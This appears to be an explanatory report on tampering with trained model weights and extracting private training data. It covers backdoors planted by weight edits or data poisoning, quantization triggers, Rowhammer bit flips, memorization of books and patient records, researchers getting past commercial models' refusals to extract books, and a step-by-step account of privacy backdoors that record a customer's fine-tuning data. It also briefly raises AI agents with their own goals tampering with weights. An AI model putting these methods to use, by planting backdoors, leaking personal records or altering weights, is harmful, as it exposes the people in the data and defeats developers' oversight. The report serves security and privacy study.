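# Tampering with Trained Model Weights: Risks to Private Data and Reliable Output

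## What model weights contain and who can change them

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to an input, such as a question about a drug. Weight tampering is any unauthorized or concealed change to those numbers, whether made during training, in the stored file, or in a computer's memory while the model runs. Weights may hold traces of the data the model learned from, including private records, and tampering can make those traces easier to extract. Tampering can also change what the model tells its users.

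### How training produces the weights

Most current models are neural networks, layers of small processing units joined by connections. A weight is the strength of one connection, in the account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. No engineer writes these numbers. They usually start out random, and training adjusts them in a very long series of small steps. At each step the training software runs the model on some examples and measures its error with a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

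new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 2, and multiplies its input by that weight. A training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6, but the model outputs 4. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 4 and its gradient with respect to the weight is −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 2.4, the output rises to 4.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. A different example would have changed the weight differently, which is how training data leaves a trace in the weights. In a large model, most examples leave only a faint trace, but some leave enough for the model to reproduce them, which researchers call memorization.

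GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Our World in Data estimates the file at roughly 700 gigabytes, which is four bytes, or 32 bits, per weight. To save memory, engineers often store weights with fewer bits each, which is called quantization. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives the example of going from 32 bits to 8, which would reduce GPT-3's file to a quarter of its size. The rounding may make the model slightly less accurate.

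During training, developers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints. The term also covers any finished set of weights that someone publishes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, often private dataset, such as a hospital's notes. It uses the same gradient steps as the original training but starts from weights that someone else may have made. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer cannot recall it after release.

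### What attackers want

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US nonprofit RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's median estimate for Grok 4, a later model from xAI, is $490 million. A thief avoids the training cost and, by RAND's estimate at the time, could have run a stolen model of GPT-4's class for less than half a cent per thousand word fragments. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version, a danger that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) stresses.

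Attackers may also want the private data a model has learned. If a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails, sharing the model can expose traces of those emails even if the emails themselves are kept secure. Another motive is to influence people who rely on the model's output. The *International AI Safety Report* describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

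An attacker may therefore want to steal the weights, to read data out of them, or to alter them, and these aims call for different kinds of access. Theft means copying the file. The original stays as it was, so the owner may notice nothing. Reading data out does not always require the file. When an attacker recovers actual training examples, the term is training-data extraction, and sometimes it takes nothing more than well-chosen questions. Security researchers call this black-box access: the attacker can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means being able to read the weights themselves, which everyone who downloads an open-weight model can do. (The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, is broader and adds knowledge of the training data and the model's design.)

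To alter the weights, an attacker must be able to write to the file or memory that holds them, but does not need to copy anything out. RAND expected the size of leading models, which runs to terabytes, to make theft easier to detect, but a change to the weights can be tiny. In an experiment reported in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights in Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, or about 0.0002%. The procedure took five and a half minutes.

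Tanveer's change was a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only under conditions its maker chose. The input or condition that activates it is called the trigger. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known early example from 2017, in which an image model read road signs correctly but classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a yellow square on it. A good trigger rarely appears in ordinary use, so routine testing is unlikely to include it. Tampering without a backdoor can also make a model worse in general, or wrong about one subject for every user who asks.

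### RAND's catalogues of attack routes

Theft of model weights has received most of the attention. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, who broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not protection against tampering. Many of the routes would work equally well for tampering, since an intruder with a stolen administrator's password can reach the weights either to copy or to change them. Other routes would not work for tampering, such as training an imitation on a model's outputs, which leaves the original unchanged.

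In July 2026, RAND extended this work with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It lists 44 routes to a different target, the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which sit in code, documents and people's heads. It presents its scheme as building on the weight framework, so the list of 38 remains RAND's catalogue for weights.

Tampering appears in another RAND product, a security guide for developers by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*. Its entry on the threat, RAND's *Model Manipulation*, covers an attacker who "alters, replaces, or steals a pretrained model", which folds theft in with tampering. The entry names four ways in:

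- compromised components from suppliers
- insiders with access to the systems where developers build or run the model
- outsiders who get in through stolen credentials, misconfigured systems or weak isolation
- interference with the process that builds and packages the model file

RAND rates the difficulty "moderate" because open model repositories have grown while checks on where a model came from remain weak. It rates the consequences "high". Its threat description is short and has none of the graded security levels that the 2024 report sets out for theft. Banerjee and Aarne, writing in June 2026, found no equivalent framework for integrity, which in security means keeping a system free of unauthorized changes.

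### Who can alter a model at each stage

During training, the people running it are best placed to tamper with the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point to junior engineers with hands-on access to the weights, and to executives who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that such insiders may work with a foreign government or a criminal group. Suppliers of training code can interfere without logging in to the developer's systems, as can participants in federated learning, where many parties train on their own data and send weight changes to a central server. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents with goals of their own, since developers increasingly use models to help build the next ones, though they judged current agents probably not capable enough to tamper this way.

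For the most advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely outside attackers. They largely dismiss financially motivated criminals, because corrupting a model earns less than stealing it or running ordinary ransomware attacks. This argument looks weaker for a less advanced model fine-tuned on private records, because criminals can sell the records.

After training, the weights are stored in a file that an intruder with write access can edit or replace. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about replacement, in which the attacker trains a corrupted version elsewhere and swaps it for the real one, than about direct edits. Adding random noise to the weights, or setting many of them to zero, makes the loss jump, and developers who log the loss at each checkpoint would see the change.

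That holds for crude damage, but Tanveer's results suggest that it does not hold for a targeted edit. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered Phi-2 had the same first choice for the next word fragment as the original at every position tested. Eight prompts is a small sample, and an attempt on the much smaller GPT-2 disturbed the model far more than Tanveer's limit for a stealthy change. Still, a developer who watched only for a drop in performance could easily have missed the Phi-2 edit.

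A company that downloads an open-weight model from a public repository depends on the uploader, anyone who may have taken over the uploader's account, and the security of the repository itself. In the workflow Tanveer describes, a developer loads the model and puts it to use, possibly without anyone first examining how it behaves. Many developers do compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, with a published value. But the two will also match if an attacker supplied both the file and the published hash.

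Private data often enters a model during fine-tuning, which also gives new people access to the weights, whether they are the company's own staff, a contractor, or the cloud service that runs the job. NIST cites research in which backdoors in a pretrained model persisted after users fine-tuned it. Attackers can also exploit quantization, which often follows fine-tuning and compresses the model by rounding its weights. Smith and Ingram describe studies in which the rounding triggers the attacker's behavior, so a buyer who tests only the full-precision version would miss it.

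Finally, when the model runs, its weights are in a server's working memory. On a cloud server, other customers' programs may share the machine. An attack called Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness of memory chips. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can disturb the cells next to it and cause a bit flip, which changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. According to NIST, the attacker must control a process on the victim's machine, but that process needs no special privileges. The attack does not change the file on disk, so its hash still matches.

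### Poisoned data and malicious code

Data poisoning is often grouped with direct tampering. The attacker plants material in the training data, and the developer's own training then changes the weights in harmful ways. NIST distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. Data poisoning can require very little material. Banerjee and Aarne cite research from the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

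Poisoning training data and editing weights can produce the same backdoor, but they require different access. An attacker who posts poisoned documents on the public web needs no access to the developer's systems, but cannot know whether the documents will pass the filters or have the intended effect. Editing the weights requires access and lets the attacker test the result before leaving. Partly because of this difference, Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned data as the main danger. Their assessment concerns leading developers, who guard their weights, whereas a stranger who offers a model for download has had full control of its weights from the start.

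Malicious code stored alongside the weights is a more conventional threat. Some model files use Pickle, a Python storage format that can run commands when a program opens the file. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, in early 2024, and that others exploiting the same weakness were still turning up a year later. This code attacks the computer that loads the file and may not change the model's answers. A malware scanner can find the code, but it would not detect a backdoor in the weights, because altered weights are only numbers. Similarly, a file format that stores only numbers keeps out malicious code but does not prevent tampering with the weights.

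### Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

An attacker may learn something about a person through membership inference, which means working out whether a model was trained on that person's record, even without recovering the record itself. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals the diagnosis. The simplest method works because gradient steps lower the model's loss on its training examples. The attacker measures the loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the loss falls below a threshold. NIST notes that most such attacks need only black-box access.

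Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what attacks of this kind can achieve. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Leaving δ aside, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference at all, and the model can learn nothing from it. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. NIST interprets it as the probability that information leaks by accident.

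The usual way to train under such a limit, DP-SGD, caps how much any single example can contribute to the gradient and then adds random noise, so that no one record can push the weights far in a recognizable direction. The noise also reduces accuracy, which tempts organizations to choose a large ε. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 census release, which corresponds to a factor of about 330 million. A bound that large guarantees a person very little. The real protection may be much better, since the formula describes the worst case and the analysis behind it is often loose. NIST therefore recommends testing as well as proof. An auditor can plant canaries, which are invented records that are easy to recognize, in the training data and then check how much they show up in the model's output.

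## Recovering training data from an unaltered model

An attacker can sometimes extract private data from a model without altering its weights, because models reproduce some of their training data word for word when given the right prompt. How much leaks varies enormously between models, and between records in the same model. This leakage is the baseline for the later cases, in which an attacker changes the weights to increase it.

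### Why models memorize

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did. The model can learn to predict most text from general patterns. For example, after training on many hospital notes, it can predict how a sentence about blood pressure will end. But no general pattern predicts the digits of a particular phone number, so the model can learn to predict them only by storing them. Such rare strings are often the most private part of a document.

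Larger models have more capacity to memorize training data. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) cites 2022 work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that memorization increases with model size and with how often a string is repeated in the training data, and that longer prompts draw out more memorized text.

Inexact copies of a passage in the training data also help a model memorize it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted invented 100-token passages in the training data of four small language models, along with altered versions of each passage. They used membership inference to measure how well the models had memorized the originals. A version with 10 tokens replaced contributed at least 60% as much to memorization as an exact copy, and a version with half its tokens replaced contributed 13% to 19% as much. The shared wording mattered most,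 since replacements that kept the meaning helped only slightly more than random ones. Doctors often copy an earlier note and edit a few words, so the records of one long hospital stay could repeat the same private details many times without any exact duplicates.

### Extraction as a probability

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim training examples from GPT-2 by generating text and filtering it for likely matches, according to *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026). That paper applies the idea to DNA and recovers long sequences from the outputs of Evo 2 7B, an unmodified genomic model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, whose developer had trained it to hold conversations and to avoid such leaks. Simple, repetitive prompts were enough at the time. The longest verbatim string they extracted was slightly over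 4,000 characters, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting books from production language models*.

These experiments proved that extraction was possible without showing how likely it was for any given passage. To measure that, researchers split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, give the model the prefix, and check whether it continues with the suffix. Models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so the result can differ from one try to the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore use a measure that Hayes and colleagues had introduced: the probability p that the model produces the exact suffix. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each calculated given everything before it:

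p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Because p is the product of the token probabilities, it shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, p is about 0.5%. For text the model has not memorized, p is normally so small that the exact suffix would never appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if p is at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand tries.

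An attacker can try more than once. With p = 0.001, each try fails with probability 0.999, and 1,000 independent tries all fail with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The passage therefore appears at least once with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

After 3,000 tries, the figure is about 95%. But if the passage contains a phone number the attacker doesn't know, the attacker may have a thousand different outputs and no way to tell which is right.

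Someone with white-box access, who holds the model's weights, can run the model once over the whole passage and compute p exactly from the probability of each token, without sampling. They must already have the passage, so this method suits an auditor or an attacker checking a guess. For example, an attacker who knows a patient's name and has ten possible diagnoses in mind could compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

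The holder of the weights also controls how the model chooses its tokens. One method, beam search, keeps only the few most probable continuations at each step. It can sometimes recover a low-p passage on the first attempt. The holder faces no output filters, and no provider is there to notice thousands of suspicious queries.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use beam search to find passages that a model reproduces with small changes. Estimating this risk by sampling can take about 100,000 tries per passage, whereas their method takes about as much computation as 20 tries. For OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model, 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages they tested were extractable nearly word for word, compared with 1.42% exactly. Some passages with no measurable risk of exact extraction had a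 risk above 85% once they allowed small differences. The privacy risk depends on where the differences fall, since a clinical note with two words changed can still reveal the diagnosis, while a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

### Books in open-weight and commercial models

Books make good test material because researchers can check a model's output against the original text word for word. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They chose half of the 200 at random, and the other half included popular books, obscure ones, and books by authors suing Meta. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce the other 50.

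Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books almost entirely. It had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but that average included essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and for 43% of the book, the model had at least a one-in-two chance of getting the next 50 tokens exactly right. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors in the lawsuit, the team reported no figure above 0.4% for any model or threshold.

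Two controls make it unlikely that the models predicted the passages without having memorized them. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. The team also tested Llama on books published after its training ended. In one of these books, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability less than a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

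Recovering scattered passages this way requires already having at least half the book, but a book the model has heavily memorized can be recovered from much less. Starting from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and using beam search, the team got Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The model generated each new stretch of text from its own earlier output, and the team's program added only the chapter headings.

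Commercial models are harder targets, because users see only the final text and providers train the models to refuse such requests and filter what they output. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025, on 13 books that mostly came from the list Llama had memorized well. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the first reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the team found a way around their safeguards. To avoid counting coincidences, the team counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

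| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Had to bypass refusals at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The team used different settings for each model and reported the best run, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models by risk. In its reported run, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorized more of the book. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, but the team extracted four almost complete books from Claude, two of them still in copyright. As expected, the team found no match for a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

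A model that refuses to repeat something may still store it. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that ordinary fine-tuning made commercial models recite up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

### Email addresses, phone numbers and patient records

Popular books are unusual because thousands of websites quote them. Maricato ran a test closer to the case of private data, using Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. He took 500 documents from the Pile, each containing a real email address or phone number, and prompted the models with the text immediately before it. Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion weights, produced the exact address or number for 83 documents (16.6%) in at least one of 32 tries. As a control, he repeated the test with unrelated text and excluded any address or number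 that the model also produced then.

The rate rose steadily with model size, from 5.6% for the version with 410 million weights. It was also higher for computer code and configuration files (35.8%) than for ordinary prose (12.1%). The test probably missed some memorized items, because an item with a 0.001 probability of appearing on each try has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 32 tries.

Patient records are more sensitive, and hospitals increasingly want models adapted to them. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System for a realistic task, suggesting a diagnosis from a patient's notes. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3-Instruct's first suggestion from 48.6% to 54.8%. The researchers had left identifying details in the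 records to see how much the models would repeat.

Across 10,000 responses, one for each training record, Llama-3-Instruct reproduced 3,192 pieces of legally protected health information. Most were dates or ages (2,212), but 901 were names and 79 were locations. The team verified each one against the original notes. They also read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the source text and found 98 other sensitive details, such as alcohol abuse and family relationships, that fall outside the standard definition of protected information.

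Memorization depended strongly on how much of the record the prompt contained. The fine-tuned model repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens from the training record in 2.3% of responses when the prompt contained 50 tokens of the record, and in 28.2% when it contained 500. Some of these matches were standard hospital wording, since the model produced matches in 7.2% of responses to the longer prompts before fine-tuning. The finding therefore applies mainly to an attacker who has part of a patient's record and wants the rest.

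A hospital that stopped training early enough to avoid memorization would have given up some diagnostic accuracy. In the team's other model, Med-Llama-3, memorization had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Later training also does not reliably erase what a model has stored. In a separate test on public medical texts, up to 87% of the passages that a model reproduced either before or after fine-tuning appeared both times.

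Models of coded health records have leaked much less. They use sequences of diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of free text to predict what will happen to a patient next. Memorization is hard to recognize in these models because a correct prediction may come from general medical patterns rather than memory of a patient's record. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) devised six tests to distinguish the two and applied them to EHRMamba2, a model trained on the hospital dataset MIMIC-IV. The model did not reveal sensitive diagnoses when given only basic facts such as a patient's age. It strongly predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients when given the first 50 codes in their records, and was correct for 72% of them.

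Some of the model's predictions had an obvious medical basis, such as an HIV diagnosis after a very low count of one type of immune cell, but others did not. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else on record, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. To investigate, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a prediction disappears after a small change, it probably depended on that individual. In the examples they describe in detail, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. They also warn that patients with rare diagnoses and those over 85, about 5% of the dataset, are easier to identify if data leaks.

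Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained a small model on 228,508 patients from the same dataset, then tested it on those patients and on others not used in training. When they prompted it with partial records of people with depression, it generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. At its best, the model was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better at completing the records of training patients.

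They then gave every patient a random label, A or B, and trained a second model on the labeled records. Since the labels had no medical meaning, a model could recover them only by memorizing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.5 for the others, so it had retained a little about the group but almost nothing usable about individuals. The team also deliberately overfitted a model to 1,000 patients. It scored 1.0, which confirmed that the test could detect strong memorization.

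These results probably differ from the Yale results largely because of the size of the model relative to its data. The model trained on 228,508 patients had about 50 million weights, whereas the Yale models had 8 billion weights and only 10,000 records to learn from. The Yale records also contained names, which the coded records did not. A hospital or company that fine-tunes a large language model on its own files is much closer to the Yale case.

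### How serious the leak is

Several findings support the view that the danger is small. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well under 1% of random passages from Books3, and most tests on coded health records found nothing usable. Extraction usually requires already having part of the text, and much of what researchers have extracted was already public. Cooper and colleagues (2025) think people are unlikely to use a language model to pirate a book, since there are easier ways.

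Average results can hide the exposure of individual people. Maricato also ran membership inference on Pythia and found that, averaged over many documents, the model's outputs gave no significant advantage over a simple classifier that never consulted the model. An auditor who relied on that result alone would have concluded that the model was safe, even though the same kind of sampling had produced the exact contact details of 83 people or organizations. Maricato cites similar results for medical classifiers by Knolle and colleagues (2026), in which average membership inference was close to guessing while a small group of patients was highly exposed.

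A low probability also gives less protection when many people use the model. If a million users each entered the same prefix, a suffix with p = 0.001 would appear about a thousand times. Although the contact details in the Pile came from a public collection, they are harder to remove from a model than from a website. A person can ask a website to delete a page, but nobody can delete the details from copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

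The risk of verbatim extraction is therefore low for most people whose words appear in a web-sized dataset. It is much higher for people whose details recur in the data, and for people in a small private dataset used to fine-tune a large model. Tests of memorization should report how many people are exposed, and how badly, as well as the average.

### Deduplication and differential privacy

The easiest protection is deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. Developers often do it anyway because it can improve the model. Cooper and colleagues (2025) list it among the training choices that significantly affect memorization, but Maricato detected no reduction in leaked contact details from training on deduplicated text. One likely reason is that deduplication usually removes exact copies or whole repeated documents, while an email address may appear in many different documents.

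Near-copies also survive the removal of duplicates. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a large training dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. For a passage that still had 1,000 exact copies, they found an average of 3,000 more versions with no more than 10% of the tokens changed. Removing every near-copy would be more effective, but it would discard legitimate text that uses similar wording.

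Hospitals commonly remove names and other identifiers before training. This helps, but Li and colleagues read 200 responses by hand and found 30 pieces of protected information that their automatic detection tool had missed.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on finding the sensitive text. Suppose that a model trained without a certain record would output the phone number in it with probability q. If the developer adds the record and trains with differential privacy, the probability is at most

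e^ε × q + δ

For a random ten-digit number, q is about one in 10 billion. At ε = 1, the limit is less than three in 10 billion, plus δ. But this guarantee covers only one record. If the same number appears in 20 records, the factor becomes e^20, or about 485 million, and the limit rises to roughly 5% before counting δ. The actual risk may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a leak. Deduplication is therefore useful alongside differential privacy, because it reduces the number of records per person.

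The loss of accuracy is uneven, because a model that can learn very little from any one record also learns very little from the only patient with a rare disease. Maricato recommends differential privacy to remedy the leaks he found. He cites a 2023 study by Lukas and colleagues in which differential privacy and the removal of identifiers each reduced exposure but also made the model less useful.

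### When weights count as personal data or as a copy

In the European Union, whether weights count as personal data depends on how likely extraction is. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model qualifies as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant, whether by direct extraction or through queries. Regulators must judge this case by case and consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a model fails the test, data protection law applies to the model itself. Publishing the weights makes the test harder to pass because it gives everyone white-box access. A model like Yale's, which reproduced 901 names, would be very unlikely to pass.

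Copyright law protects creative expression, so it would not cover a phone number, but copyright cases also raise the question of whether weights contain their training data. On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court Munich I ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court found that the models behind ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this memorization was a reproduction under copyright law, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the lyrics could be obtained without deceptive prompting. The judges considered the way the weights store a text irrelevant, as long as the text can be recovered.

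Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that this stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining. Days earlier, Britain's High Court had taken the opposite view in the picture agency Getty Images' case against the image-model developer Stability AI. It held that the weights contained no copies of the pictures, as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* explains.

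The Munich ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed, and the case summary lists the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court Munich. MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* reported that the appeal would probably focus on memorization. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judgment mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, then before the EU's Court of Justice, that could clarify the rules for all member states.

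GEMA won a second case in the Munich court on July 31, 2026, this time against the AI music company Suno (n-tv, *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen*, 2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges again treated memorization in the model as reproduction, and compared it to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. They had heard evidence from academic research on extraction.

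American courts have not settled whether a model's weights can count as copies of its training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Meta won in 2025, the court did not analyze this question and found little proof that the model reproduced the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that Llama 3.1 70B may well count as a derivative of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, though not of most other books. If it does, every download of the model could be a separate act of distribution, unless the fair use exception applies. Damages can reach $150,000 for each infringed work, and a court could order the developer to destroy its copies of the model.

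## Pretrained weights altered to record the data they are later trained on

Ordinary models memorize private data by accident, but a supplier can also alter a model before release so that a customer's fine-tuning writes private examples into the weights. Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed how in *Privacy Backdoors*. In their scenario, a customer downloads the altered model and fine-tunes it on data the supplier never sees, using code that has not been tampered with. Anyone who later obtains the fine-tuned weights can subtract the original weights and recover some of the private examples from the difference.

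### How one unit records an example

The attack relies on a basic unit of a neural network. The unit multiplies each number in its input by a weight, then adds up the results and one more trainable number, the bias. With x for the input, w for the weights and b for the bias, it computes w·x + b. If the result is positive, the unit is active and outputs it. Otherwise the unit outputs zero, and training on that input does not change its weights.

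Suppose one training example activates the unit. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output, meaning how fast the loss would rise if the output rose. Raising the first weight slightly raises the output by that amount times the first number in x, so the gradient for the first weight is g times that number. For all the weights together, the gradient is gx. Raising the bias raises the output one for one, so its gradient is simply g. With a learning rate of η, a training step makes these changes:

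change in w = −ηgx

change in b = −ηg

Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the training example itself.

For instance, let x = (2, 5, 1), η = 0.1 and g = 3. The weights change by −0.3 × (2, 5, 1) = (−0.6, −1.5, −0.3), and the bias changes by −0.3. Dividing each weight's change by the bias's change gives x = (2, 5, 1). Both η and g cancel out, so the attacker needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and a supplier already has the first set.

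Researchers had already used this division in federated learning, where a malicious server sees the weight changes as they arrive. Feng and Tramèr's attacker sees only the final model, after thousands of further training steps that could overwrite the record.

### Making the unit record once and then stay inactive

If two examples activate the same unit, it records a blend of the two. Suppose (4, 1, 3), with g = 1, is in the same batch as the example above. The weights then change by (−1.0, −1.6, −0.6) and the bias by −0.4. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (2.5, 4, 1.5), which matches neither example.

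To avoid this, the attacker sets the bias low enough that very few inputs activate the unit. At least one example in the whole dataset should activate it, but rarely more than one in a batch, the group of examples that training processes in a single step. The range between these limits is wide. In one experiment, the customer's dataset had about 6,100 images, processed in batches of 128. Feng and Tramèr set the bias so that roughly one image in a thousand would activate a unit. About six images in the dataset would then activate it, and only about one batch in eight would contain any of them.

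The unit must also ignore the other five or so images once it has recorded one. The training step that makes the record can itself shut the unit off. If x̂ is the recorded example, the step lowers the unit's output for any later input x by

ηg(x̂·x + 1)

With the numbers above, x̂ = (2, 5, 1) and a later input of (4, 1, 3) give x̂·x = 16, so the output falls by 0.3 × 17 = 5.1. If the unit would have produced 4 before, w·x + b is now −1.1 and the unit stays inactive. The attacker ensures that the inputs contain no negative numbers, so the output always falls, and a large enough g pushes it below zero for every input. Feng and Tramèr compare the result to a latch, the circuit that holds one bit in a computer's memory.

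To get a large positive g, they connect the unit to the model's answer through a very large weight. When the unit activates, it outweighs the rest of the model and pushes the answer toward an essentially arbitrary category. That answer is usually wrong, so training pushes the unit's output down sharply. If the answer happens to be right, training pushes the output up, and the unit stays open and corrupts its record. With C categories, the probability of this failure is about 1/C, or one in ten for a task with ten categories.

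Feng and Tramèr first tried the method on a small network with 64 such units. They trained it for 20 passes over 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories. Most of the images they recovered were indistinguishable from the originals.

### Recovering images and sentences from transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, are harder to alter in this way. They process an input as separate tokens, so a simple recording unit would pick up single words from many different sentences. Feng and Tramèr therefore gave every token two extra codes. One marks the token's position, and the other, an average over all the input's tokens, identifies the input it belongs to. A group of units could then respond together to all the tokens of one input.

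Transformers also repeatedly rescale their activations, which can weaken the gradient that should shut a unit off. Their usual activation function, GELU, never switches off completely, so a unit that has shut off still picks up traces of later examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights that carry the attacker's signals through the model. A unit that fails to shut off can produce gradients large enough to ruin the model for its real task.

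The team altered two widely used models, ViT-B/32 for images and BERT for text. They reported recovering "dozens" of examples across several tasks, without giving an exact number. The images came from Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. They were recognizable but small and gray because the team had compressed them to save space in the model. The text came from TREC, a collection of 5,452 questions. Many recovered questions were nearly perfect, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", though some had stray words at the end. One output mixed a question about Japanese cities with another about an admiral.

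These results come from favorable conditions. The team used fewer recording units than categories, so that all the units would probably close, and reported only runs in which the model still worked. They note that a customer whose fine-tuning failed would presumably try again with other settings.

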